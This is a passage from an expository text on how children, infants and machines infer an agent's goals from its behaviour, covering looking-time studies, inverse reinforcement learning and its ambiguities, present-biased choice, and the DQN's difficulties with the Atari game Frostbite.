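Five-year-olds can make some of these inferences about puppets. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed children choices like those of Ernie, who took the watermelon only when the banana was on the tall box. The children concluded that the puppet preferred the treat it had passed up but would not go to much trouble to get it. When they knew what Cookie Monster and Grover liked, they could also tell which of the two could not climb.

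Danger is a harder case, because the harm may never happen. Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) define danger in *What Could Go Wrong* as how bad the outcome would be if an action failed. They tested 108 adults and 36 children aged 6 and 7 with an animated red ball called Wendi, who jumped over trenches to reach objects and never fell in. The trenches were equally wide, so each jump took the same effort, but they came in seven depths.

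Adults and children both expected her to choose the shallower of two trenches, and their confidence grew by 12 to 13 points on a 100-point scale for each extra unit of difference in depth. Both also expected her to risk a deeper trench for an object she liked more. Each step up the seven levels of her stated liking raised the predicted depth by about 12 points among adults and 7 among children.

The reverse inference, from Wendi's actions to her preferences, was much weaker. Participants saw that Wendi would jump one trench for an object but refuse a trench 2 units deeper, and rated how much she liked the object. Adults' ratings rose by only about 3 points for each unit of depth that she accepted, and children's did not change reliably. This is hard for the calculus to explain, because people who can predict behaviour from rewards and costs, and can run that model backwards, should be able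 to infer the reward. Gjata and colleagues suggest that the children may have misunderstood the question "How does she feel about this thing?" and answered how Wendi felt about the jump. The children's answers to the other questions show that they understood the danger, but do not show that they could infer a preference from it.

Gjata and colleagues' data also do not settle how people count danger as a cost. People may subtract a fixed penalty for a frightening action, much as they do for effort, or they may imagine both the successful jump and the fall and weigh each by its probability.

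### Barriers, ramps and gaps

Infants can't rate anything on a scale, so researchers measure how long they look at a scene. In a 2017 study, Liu and colleagues tested 80 ten-month-olds in three experiments. In the first, infants watched a target character hop and make a noise. The agent turned and set off towards it, and a barrier dropped into the agent's path. The agent looked up at the top of the barrier, then either said a pleased "Mmmm!" and jumped over or said a neutral "Hmmm…" and went back. As in the worked example, it would jump a higher barrier for one target than for the other.

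After six such trials, the agent appeared midway between the two targets on level ground and went repeatedly to one of them. Infants looked longer when it chose the target for which it had jumped only the low barrier. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps, and then with gaps in the floor:

| Experiment | Infants | What made one target costlier | Looking at lower-value choice | Looking at higher-value choice | Effect (standard deviations) |
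|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | Higher, longer and faster jump | 28.41 s | 21.79 s | 0.50 |
| Ramps | 24 | Steeper climb | 30.94 s | 27.05 s | 0.41 |
| Gaps | 32 | Longer and faster jump | 23.05 s | 17.47 s | 0.40 |
| All three | 80 | | 26.99 s | 21.64 s | 0.42 |

Overall, infants looked about 25% longer at the lower-value choice, a difference of just over 5 seconds. This is modest compared with the variation between infants (the standard deviation was about 14 seconds for each choice), so many individual infants may not have shown the effect.

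The researchers changed the obstacle each time to rule out simpler explanations. With barriers, infants might have responded to the distance or speed of the jump, so the ramps controlled for both. A steeper ramp still took the agent higher, and infants might have learned that agents climb higher for things they like. The gaps removed this difference, because every jump over them had the same height and duration. Unlike any single feature of the movement, effort explains all three results.

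Before that experiment, infants saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter, so a wide gap could have looked dangerous as well as tiring to cross. The experiment does not show which cost the infants used. Liu, Pepe and Ganesh Kumar (2022) separated danger from effort by showing 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months an agent that jumped over trenches of varying depth. The infants expected the agent to avoid danger and to prefer the goal for which it had risked the deeper trench. Ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently on the same tasks, which suggests that infants may understand effort as a cost before they understand danger as one.

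### From looking times to a calculus

Longer looking does not necessarily mean surprise. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ten years of large infant studies, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) write that it could also mean interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish between these. Liu and colleagues did not know beforehand whether an unexpected choice would make infants look for more or less time, so for the barriers they tested for a difference in either direction. They then predicted longer looking for the ramps and gaps, and found it both times. They had publicly registered the prediction for the gaps before running that study. This makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't settle what the looking expresses.

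A preference for novelty alone would have produced the opposite result. The agent did not jump over anything during the test, so its level approach to the higher-value target was a bigger change from what infants had seen before, and a preference for novelty should have made them look longer when it chose that target. A preference for the familiar could explain the observed result, since infants do sometimes look longer at familiar things. McMillan and colleagues describe the shift between the two preferences as poorly understood.

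A study of younger infants shows how a control condition can help with this problem. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, showed 20 infants an agent that jumped just high enough to clear a series of tall barriers. The agent then met a very low barrier and made either a low jump, which was new, or one of the high jumps the infants had seen before. Infants looked for an average of 16.24 seconds at the wasteful high jump and 11.35 seconds at the low one. A preference for familiar or dramatic movement could explain this difference, but another 20 infants, who saw the same jumps with the barriers behind the goal, where they blocked nothing, showed no preference for the high jump. The contrast between the two groups is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Liu and Spelke left out one unusual infant.

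Those six-month-olds might also have learned during the experiment that the agent jumps as high as the barrier. Liu and Spelke tested this with a third group of 20 infants, who first watched the agent jump for no reason and then saw a barrier in its way for the first time. These infants had no chance to learn how its jumps matched the barriers, but they still looked longer at the high jump (12.54 seconds against 10.20). Liu and Spelke conclude that infants already expect agents in general to keep costs low. The infants could still have measured cost by the length of the path, which is why the ramps in the ten-month-old study matter.

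Infants could expect an agent to avoid unnecessary effort without using its effort to infer how much it values a target. In the experiment with ten-month-olds, the agent approached both targets equally often, its successful jumps took equally long, and it made the same pleased sound before each one, so none of these could have shown infants which target it preferred. However, the targets behaved like characters, so if the infants were surprised, they may have been judging whom the agent was attached to rather than how much it valued each target. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* argues that infants draw conclusions of this kind when one character helps another. The calculus can treat attachment as a reward, but the barrier experiments would then be weaker evidence about how infants judge people's desire for food or toys.

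The last step, from a preference based on cost to a utility calculation, is the least secure. Infants could reach the same expectation with a rule such as "an agent likes best what it works hardest for". This rule only requires ranking effort and liking, without subtracting cost from reward or using probabilities or a rationality parameter. Liu and colleagues similarly describe their result as evidence that infants rank rewards. The adult experiments are better evidence for the quantities in the calculus, because they test how strongly people draw a conclusion as well as which conclusion they draw.

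Instead of a utility calculus, infants might have separate skills, such as one for spotting efficient movement and another for remembering which object someone picks. Liu and colleagues tested this with computational models, some of which used only costs, only rewards, or particular visible cues to effort or value. Only the full model, with abstract costs and rewards, accounted for both their own results and earlier findings on efficiency and choice. This is a good argument against each of the simpler models. Several rules together could still account for the same findings, but one of them would have to link effort to liking, which is the central claim of the calculus.

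It is also unclear what infants think effort is. They may have a psychological idea of exertion, or a physical idea of force applied over a distance. Ten-month-olds can't jump barriers themselves, but they may draw on their experience of lifting their arms or keeping their balance. These studies also don't show whether infants take mental effort into account, for instance by expecting someone to choose a route that is easier to plan. Evidence about mental effort is limited for adults too. Ying and colleagues suggest that the effort of reasoning about others may lead people to explore alone, but the model of their game penalizes turns spent watching and has no separate penalty for thinking.

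The trench studies are puzzling because one-year-olds appeared to infer how much an agent valued a goal from the danger it would accept to reach it, but children of 6 and 7 did not. The older children may have misunderstood the question. The infants' looking times may also reflect only a rough expectation about what the agent will do next, and a child needs more than that to judge how much the agent likes something.

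### Replications

The most relevant large studies come from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. Its first project, run in 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the melodic speech adults use with babies, although a few laboratories found the opposite. McMillan and colleagues report that several later projects found no effect or the reverse of the expected one.

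In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues found that infants preferred a character who helped another over one who hindered it. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, then coordinated a replication in 37 laboratories, which did not find the preference either. McMillan and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether the result failed to replicate because of the phenomenon itself, the method or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

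*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference for helpers, by measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. It suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and that its scene, in which one character helps another with a ball, may produce a larger effect than the hill and box scenes that most replications used.

These experiments test whether infants favour a helper. They don't vary how much effort a goal takes or test whether infants can infer which goal an agent prefers. An infant could infer that an agent values a target and still have no preference between helpers and hinderers, so the failed replications are not evidence against the 2017 result. They are a reason to trust any small infant study less until other laboratories have repeated it. Another ManyBabies project, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues,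 2026), is relevant to the method because it used looking time among other measures. It tested whether infants learn abstract patterns and did not involve agents or goals. McMillan and colleagues count it among the null or reversed results.

*Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* adds task difficulty to the helper experiments. In its first experiment, 16-month-olds chose between an agent that had helped someone up a steep slope and one that had helped someone up a shallow slope, and they tended to choose the first. But only 20 toddlers completed the choice, and they chose by reaching, the measure used in Schlingloff and colleagues' unsuccessful replication.

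None of the ManyBabies projects that McMillan and colleagues review repeats the experiments with barriers, ramps or gaps. The direct evidence that infants infer a goal's value from the cost of reaching it therefore still comes from the study of 80 ten-month-olds and the later trench experiments. Shari Liu was an author of both studies, so no independent team has yet run a test on the same scale as the helper replication.

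## When behaviour does not settle the goal

An observer who applies the calculus correctly can still get someone's goal wrong. The calculus relies on an assumption about how agents choose, and changing that assumption changes the rewards inferred from the same behaviour. Machine-learning researchers have to deal with this problem if they want to recover an agent's actual reward, but psychologists can often set it aside because they want to know what people infer, whether or not it is true.

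### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Their version of the problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A reinforcement learner uses rewards to find a good policy, while IRL uses a policy, or a sample of behaviour, to find the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function that would make them behave well in a particular task. A machine could copy the policy directly, but Ng and Russell thought a reward function was often a much shorter description of the behaviour. A reward function also adapts better when the surroundings change.

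Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives what this requires when rewards depend only on the state. In every state s, the agent's own action π(s) must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action a would lead to:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over the possible next states s′. V is the value of following the agent's policy, and this value depends on the reward. Any reward function that satisfies all these inequalities explains the behaviour perfectly.

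Later versions allow for mistakes. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, combines a prior on the possible rewards with the same choice rule as the calculus. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes in its later form that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[ Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ))) ]

H is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets the size of the bonus. As in the Bayesian version, better actions are exponentially more likely. But the Bayesian version values an action as if the agent will make no mistakes afterwards, while the maximum-entropy version accounts for later randomness. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that economists reached the same formula separately in their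 models of dynamic discrete choice. The standard method in both fields is to pick the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

If every state is worth zero, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. The all-zero reward therefore satisfies all of Ng and Russell's inequalities. They excluded it by choosing the reward under which the agent's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Models that assume noisy choices exclude it without an extra rule, because an agent with nothing to gain would act at random.

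Potential-based shaping is harder to exclude. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the woman needs a stool to reach a banana on a high shelf. The banana is worth 10, the stool is worth nothing and γ is 0.9. Fetching the stool and then taking the banana is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose holding the stool has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. Fetching the stool then gives a reward of 4.5 and taking the banana gives 10 − 5 = 5, so the plan is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. If she fetches the stool and puts it back, she gains 4.5 and then loses 5, for a total value of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, the same as without the potential. If she holds the stool forever, she loses 0.5 a step, and these discounted losses cancel the initial gain.

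One reward function describes a person who wants only the banana, and the other describes a person who also enjoys picking up stools and dislikes letting go of them. The two would behave identically, so nobody could tell from behaviour whether the stool was a sub-goal or something the person valued for itself. A Bayesian observer can start with a prior that people are unlikely to enjoy picking up stools, but both reward functions give every action the same probability, so further observation will not change the odds between them.

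This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If the Bayesian or maximum-entropy model describes the agent correctly, the reward it recovers ranks policies correctly. A robot planning in the same room with the same γ would serve the woman equally well with either of her reward functions.

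### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer must infer that as well. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Behaviour depends on a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. In symbols, π = p(R).
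2. Observation can reveal only the policy. Even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, any pair of planner and reward that produces this policy fits the evidence perfectly.
3. Every possible reward belongs to at least one such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy anyway.
4. Preferring simpler pairs does not single out the right one.
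5. The observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner or the reward that does not come from observing behaviour alone.

In the kitchen, at least three pairs fit what the woman does:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | R | She likes bananas enough to walk for one |
| Chooses the worst action | −R | She hates what she is doing and always acts against her own interests |
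| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 | She wants nothing and simply walks to the far table |

The second pair works because the action with the lowest value under −R has the highest value under R. A machine that accepted this pair and tried to help her would do the opposite of what she wants.

The fourth step is surprising because scientists normally use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pair with zero reward consists of the policy and a few short instructions, so it is close to the simplest possible pair.

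The true explanation need not be shorter than the zero-reward pair. "She wants the banana" is shorter than a list of her movements, but if a short description of her reward and planner generates those movements, the zero-reward pair can use the same description without calling any part of it a reward. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't help, because the zero-reward agent needs little more time than the policy does.

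The true planner-reward pair probably needs additional information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people's preferences would have to state the size of this effect for each product. Judgments about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures and change over time for one person, so the policy alone is unlikely to determine them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't separate what a person wants (R) from its opposite (−R), because reversing both the planner and the reward takes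 only two minus signs.

### What the observer can add

Most IRL methods assume that people generally do what serves their interests. This excludes the woman who always acts against her own interests and the woman who wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann do not object to such assumptions, which they call normative. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, which would be impossible without shared assumptions of this kind. Liu and Spelke found that six-month-olds expect efficient action, an expectation that may be one of these assumptions.

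Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise fails when their mistakes follow a pattern. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Anyone who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. A model with only random noise does not favour this explanation over one in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. Attributing the delay to a preference for immediate rewards, for example, may lead to the conclusion that the student enjoys writing through the night.

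Watching the agent in many environments narrows the possible rewards if the observer knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that the inferred reward will carry over to new environments, even though some ambiguity remains, if the observed environments differ enough in how actions change the state. But Shah and colleagues point out that when the planner is unknown, more environments cannot rule out −R, because an agent that minimises −R behaves exactly like an agent that maximises R in every environment.

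A third approach is to learn people's biases from cases where the observer already knows what they want. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce how simulated agents planned in navigation tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer rewards in new tasks. The agents included one that gave in to nearby temptations, one that underestimated risks and one that could see only a few steps ahead. Inferences made with the learned planner were sometimes better than those based on a wrong assumption about the agent's biases. However, the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

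Better networks could reduce that loss, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from cases with known rewards. This approach avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it uses information besides behaviour. But somebody has to supply those rewards. A researcher who pays participants for points in a game can reasonably assume that they want points. Known rewards are much harder to find for choices about health, work or family, where people's biases may also be different.

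### Planners with limited time

Researchers can also build known human limitations into the model of the agent. For example, planning takes effort, so people often think a few steps ahead, act, and then think again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a method called sequential inverse plan search (SIPS).

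In their model, the agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of states that it may consider before it has to act. It is more likely to explore states with a low estimated total cost, meaning the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal:

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−estimated total cost of s / noise)

When the budget runs out, the agent carries out the partial plan it has found. It plans again only when it reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens.

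The observer's program keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal and a partial plan. After each observation, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what the agent did. It drops unlikely hypotheses, but can bring a goal back if later actions make it plausible again. Unlike the 2009 model of Baker and colleagues, it doesn't need to work out the best action in every state for every goal before it starts.

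One test shows how SIPS interprets a failed plan. The agent is in a maze with three gems and locked doors, and each key can be used only once. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and unlocks a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. This is a mistake because it needed to collect two other keys first, and it can no longer reach the blue gem. SIPS favours none of the three gems after the agent picks up the first key, rates red as unlikely when the agent passes that door, and settles on blue when it opens the other one. A perfect planner seeking the blue gem would never have opened that door. A planner with a small planning budget might well have opened it because it led closer to the gem, so the mistake is evidence for blue.

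Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL in four domains. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the agent's path, and the average computing time per step:

| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS accuracy | Bayesian IRL accuracy | SIPS time | Bayesian IRL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
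| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Detecting cyberattacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 s | 1,069 s |

Bayesian IRL did best by a wide margin in the taxi domain, which has only 125 states. In the gem and cyberattack domains it did no better than guessing because it could not finish computing the agent's best policy, so the comparison partly reflects computing power. Another version of Bayesian IRL, which was given in advance the states the agent would visit, was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains at this point in the path, but it could not be used to follow an agent in real time.

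The test also favoured SIPS, because the agents' imperfect paths were generated by the same planning model that SIPS assumes. On paths from five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks. In a pilot with eight human judges, its estimates correlated with the judges' average at 0.89, against 0.51 for the better-informed version of Bayesian IRL. When an agent on one of the paths turned back for a second key, the judges' estimates and those of SIPS shifted to a different gem. Bayesian IRL still gave the first gem a high probability, because under its model, undoing an earlier step is a fairly likely random slip.

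SIPS considers only a fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends it to open-ended goals, so an i stacked on an n can suggest that the agent is spelling "pink". Ying and colleagues used a method derived from SIPS to infer the other figure's goal in their treasure game. These methods do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because a search budget is also an assumption about the planner. But it is more realistic than assuming random noise, and researchers can check it against other evidence about how people plan.

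### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model turn into large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that this depends on the type of error. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error. The Bayesian model with β tolerates a wrong value of β, which changes only the scale of the inferred reward. If the observer needs only the best policy, not the full ranking, the Bayesian model also works for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often.

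Errors in γ are far more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. If the observer's γ differs even slightly from the agent's, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the environment.

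In the stool example, suppose that holding the stool has a potential of 200 instead of 5. With γ = 0.9, the woman still behaves as before. Fetching the stool now gives a reward of 180 and taking the banana gives −190, so the whole plan is worth 180 − 171 = 9, while fetching the stool and holding it forever is worth 0. A robot that plans with this reward but uses γ = 0.89 would hold the stool forever and never take the banana, because holding the stool is then worth 18.2 and the plan to take the banana is worth only 10.9.

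These are worst cases, and an observer who assumes that nobody values a stool at 180 would avoid this one. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may remove some of the problems, as long as the limits don't exclude the true reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, deliberately chosen biases could cause arbitrarily large errors. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so better models of people should give better inferences.

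*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a still more optimistic result. If a slightly mistaken expert behaves like someone with a slightly different reward, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, since it is the type of mistake they found the Bayesian and maximum-entropy models tolerate. It is unclear how many human mistakes are of this type. Misjudging how much one will enjoy a meal may be, but repeatedly abandoning one's own plans may not.

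Experiments suggest that using the wrong model of an agent can distort inferences about its goals more than the agent's irrationality does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inferences that used the correct model of an agent's bias with inferences that assumed only random noise. The choice of model affected accuracy much more than the type of bias did. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes the agent saw both rewards will conclude that the distant one can't be worth much more.

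The observer can make a similar mistake about the available options. If a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, an observer who thinks she saw both will conclude that she prefers the expensive brand. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, this error leads the observer towards the opposite of the true reward.

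Work from 2025 and 2026 has found further sources of error. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider records that leave out something the decision-maker could see. A doctor may choose a treatment because the patient looks unwell, which will seem wrong to anyone who has only the test results. Their method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the agent's policy stays the same, since a beginner's choices partly reflect what they haven't learned yet. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who fail to notice obstacles. The paper compares its model with a standard IRL model that assumes unlimited attention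 and can explain such lapses only through an extra reward, in this case for moving over patches of ice.

A model may be wrong without showing any sign of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward a wrong model derives from behaviour is still well defined, but may not be the agent's actual reward.

### Someone who keeps buying cigarettes

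A man buys cigarettes every evening but tells his friends he is trying to quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a smoker like him as someone whose behaviour a model might predict well without identifying what he values.

People often give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Many would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes a common way to model this, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of everything after the present by a fixed factor. Call this factor b, and ignore ordinary discounting. Two explanations of the man's behaviour might then be:

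| | Pleasure of smoking | Later harm | b | Utility of buying, at the shop | Utility of buying, as he sees it that morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Would-be quitter | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 | 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1 |

At the shop, buying has a utility of 1 for both men. With β = 2, both buy cigarettes 88% of the time, so a year of purchases would not help an observer tell them apart. If the observer's model has no present bias, it gives a man who minds the harm this much only a 1.8% chance of buying on any evening. After two purchases, the observer would put the odds that he is content to smoke at more than 2,000 to 1.

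The choices the man makes in advance are better evidence of his goal. Suppose he knows he will buy cigarettes if he passes the shop, and in the morning he can choose a route home that avoids it but adds 0.5 to the effort of the trip. The contented smoker would lose a utility of 1 and make the extra effort, so he takes the detour only 5% of the time. For the would-be quitter, the detour is worth −0.25 and the usual route −1, so he takes the detour 82% of the time. If the two explanations seemed equally likely before, seeing him take the detour once raises the probability that he wants to quit to about 95%.

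The absence of a detour is weaker evidence of what an agent wants. Evans and colleagues distinguish sophisticated agents, who foresee that they will give in, from naive ones, who expect to stick to their plans. A naive quitter sees no need to avoid the shop. In one of their examples, an agent eats at a doughnut shop on two days out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, while a model that doesn't allow for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. They also showed 120 people that the agent usually preferred the café, then asked them to explain similar routes. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or took a longer route to avoid it.

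Even this model doesn't settle what the smoker really wants. It treats his view in the morning as his preference and his choice at the shop as the result of a bias. Somebody else could fit the same purchases and detours by treating the choice at the shop as his real preference and the morning's resolution as guilt or wishful thinking. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise describes inconsistency over time as an obstacle to learning a person's "true" objective. What he tells his friends is useful evidence, but only if the observer assumes that he means it. An observer who knows that nicotine is addictive, and that many former smokers are glad they stopped, has good reason to side with the man's view in the morning. That reason comes from knowledge about other people, which his own purchases could not have supplied.

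## Why sub-goals defeated learning from reward

The would-be quitter who takes the longer way home accepts a small inconvenience so that he won't face a worse choice later. An observer who uses the utility calculus assumes that agents can plan like this. In the 2010s, programs that learned from reward alone often failed to plan this way, and some researchers who had developed the calculus used one of those failures to argue that machine learning lacked something people have.

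### Counting the moves

Tasks with chains of sub-goals are hard to learn because random moves rarely reach the reward. Suppose a player has 4 possible actions at each step and gets no reward until it has made 15 exact moves in a row. Only one of the 4¹⁵ possible sequences earns the reward, so a program that moves at random needs about 1.07 billion attempts, on average, to succeed once.

Now suppose the same 15 moves pass through three sub-goals, five moves apart, and the program recognises each sub-goal and keeps its progress on reaching it. It then has to find one sequence out of 4⁵, or 1,024, three times. That takes 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 attempts, about 350,000 times fewer.

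The program needs to be able to save its progress and to recognise sub-goals. Saving doesn't help if the program can't tell which positions matter, because it has 1,024 positions to continue from after five moves and more than a million after ten. A program that recognises a sub-goal but has to start from the beginning after every mistake must also learn to repeat the moves that led there.

This is an extreme case, because in most games many sequences lead to the same place. On an open grid, 15 moves up, down, left or right can end on only 256 squares, so a program that keeps track of squares instead of sequences has much less to search. But an Atari game can have up to 18 actions, a plan may take hundreds of moves, and one mistake can end the attempt.

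The best-known learner of the period was the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the company DeepMind developed for Atari games. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, it learned joystick actions directly from the pixels on the screen, without features that people had designed by hand. Q(s, a) is the total reward that a player can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. A neural network estimates this number for every action. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one in order to explore. After each move, it shifts its estimate for that move towards

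r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The rule passes value backwards one step at a time, so the stool under the high shelf gains value only after the program has learned the value of the banana. Until the program gets its first banana, nothing it has learned favours the stool over anything else in the room.

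### The Frostbite challenge

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and a colleague (2016) turned one of the DQN's weak games into a challenge for the field. They acknowledged that the 2015 version of the program matched or beat a professional gamer on 29 of 49 Atari games. But it had particular trouble with games that called for longer plans, such as the 1983 game Frostbite.

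In Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo before time runs out. Ice floes drift left and right across the water. Each time the player lands on a white floe, the igloo gains a piece and the floe turns blue, after which it adds nothing. Fish earn extra points, but falling in the water or meeting a bear, crab, clam or snow goose can be fatal. The player therefore has to time each jump so that another is possible afterwards. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it safely to finish the level.

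The professional had about two hours of practice and scored 4,335 points on average. The DQN trained on 200 million frames, which is about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame about eight more times from memory. It scored less than 10% of the professional's average. A later variant that chose more carefully which memories to replay reached 83% of that average, and another that also changed the structure of the network reached 96%. Both still learned slowly. The first variant scored 46% after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

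Ullman and Tenenbaum also played the game, after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 3,520 after about 5 minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about 5 minutes and 6,710 after at most 20. Lake and colleagues call these experiments informal, and ordinary players do much worse. In an online study by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025), people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes averaged 1,373 points, about a third of the professional's score. They still needed only a few minutes to get well above random play, which no DQN could do.

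The utility calculus applies most directly to learning the game from the YouTube videos. Lake and colleagues point out that a child watching someone play can assume the figure on the screen seeks rewards and avoids harm, and infer from its movements which objects are good or bad. A DQN cannot learn this way because it learns only from its own play. However, nobody compared the two authors' scores with and without the videos, so the results don't show how much this inference helped.

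Lake and colleagues also listed other goals that a person could adopt at once, using what they already knew about the game:

- get the lowest possible score, or come as close as possible to a number such as 300 without going over it
- beat a friend, but only just
- stay alive as long as possible, or die as quickly as possible
- finish every level at the last possible moment
- reach the furthest unexplored level, whatever the score
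- look for hidden surprises
- catch as many fish as possible
- touch every floe once and only once
- teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible

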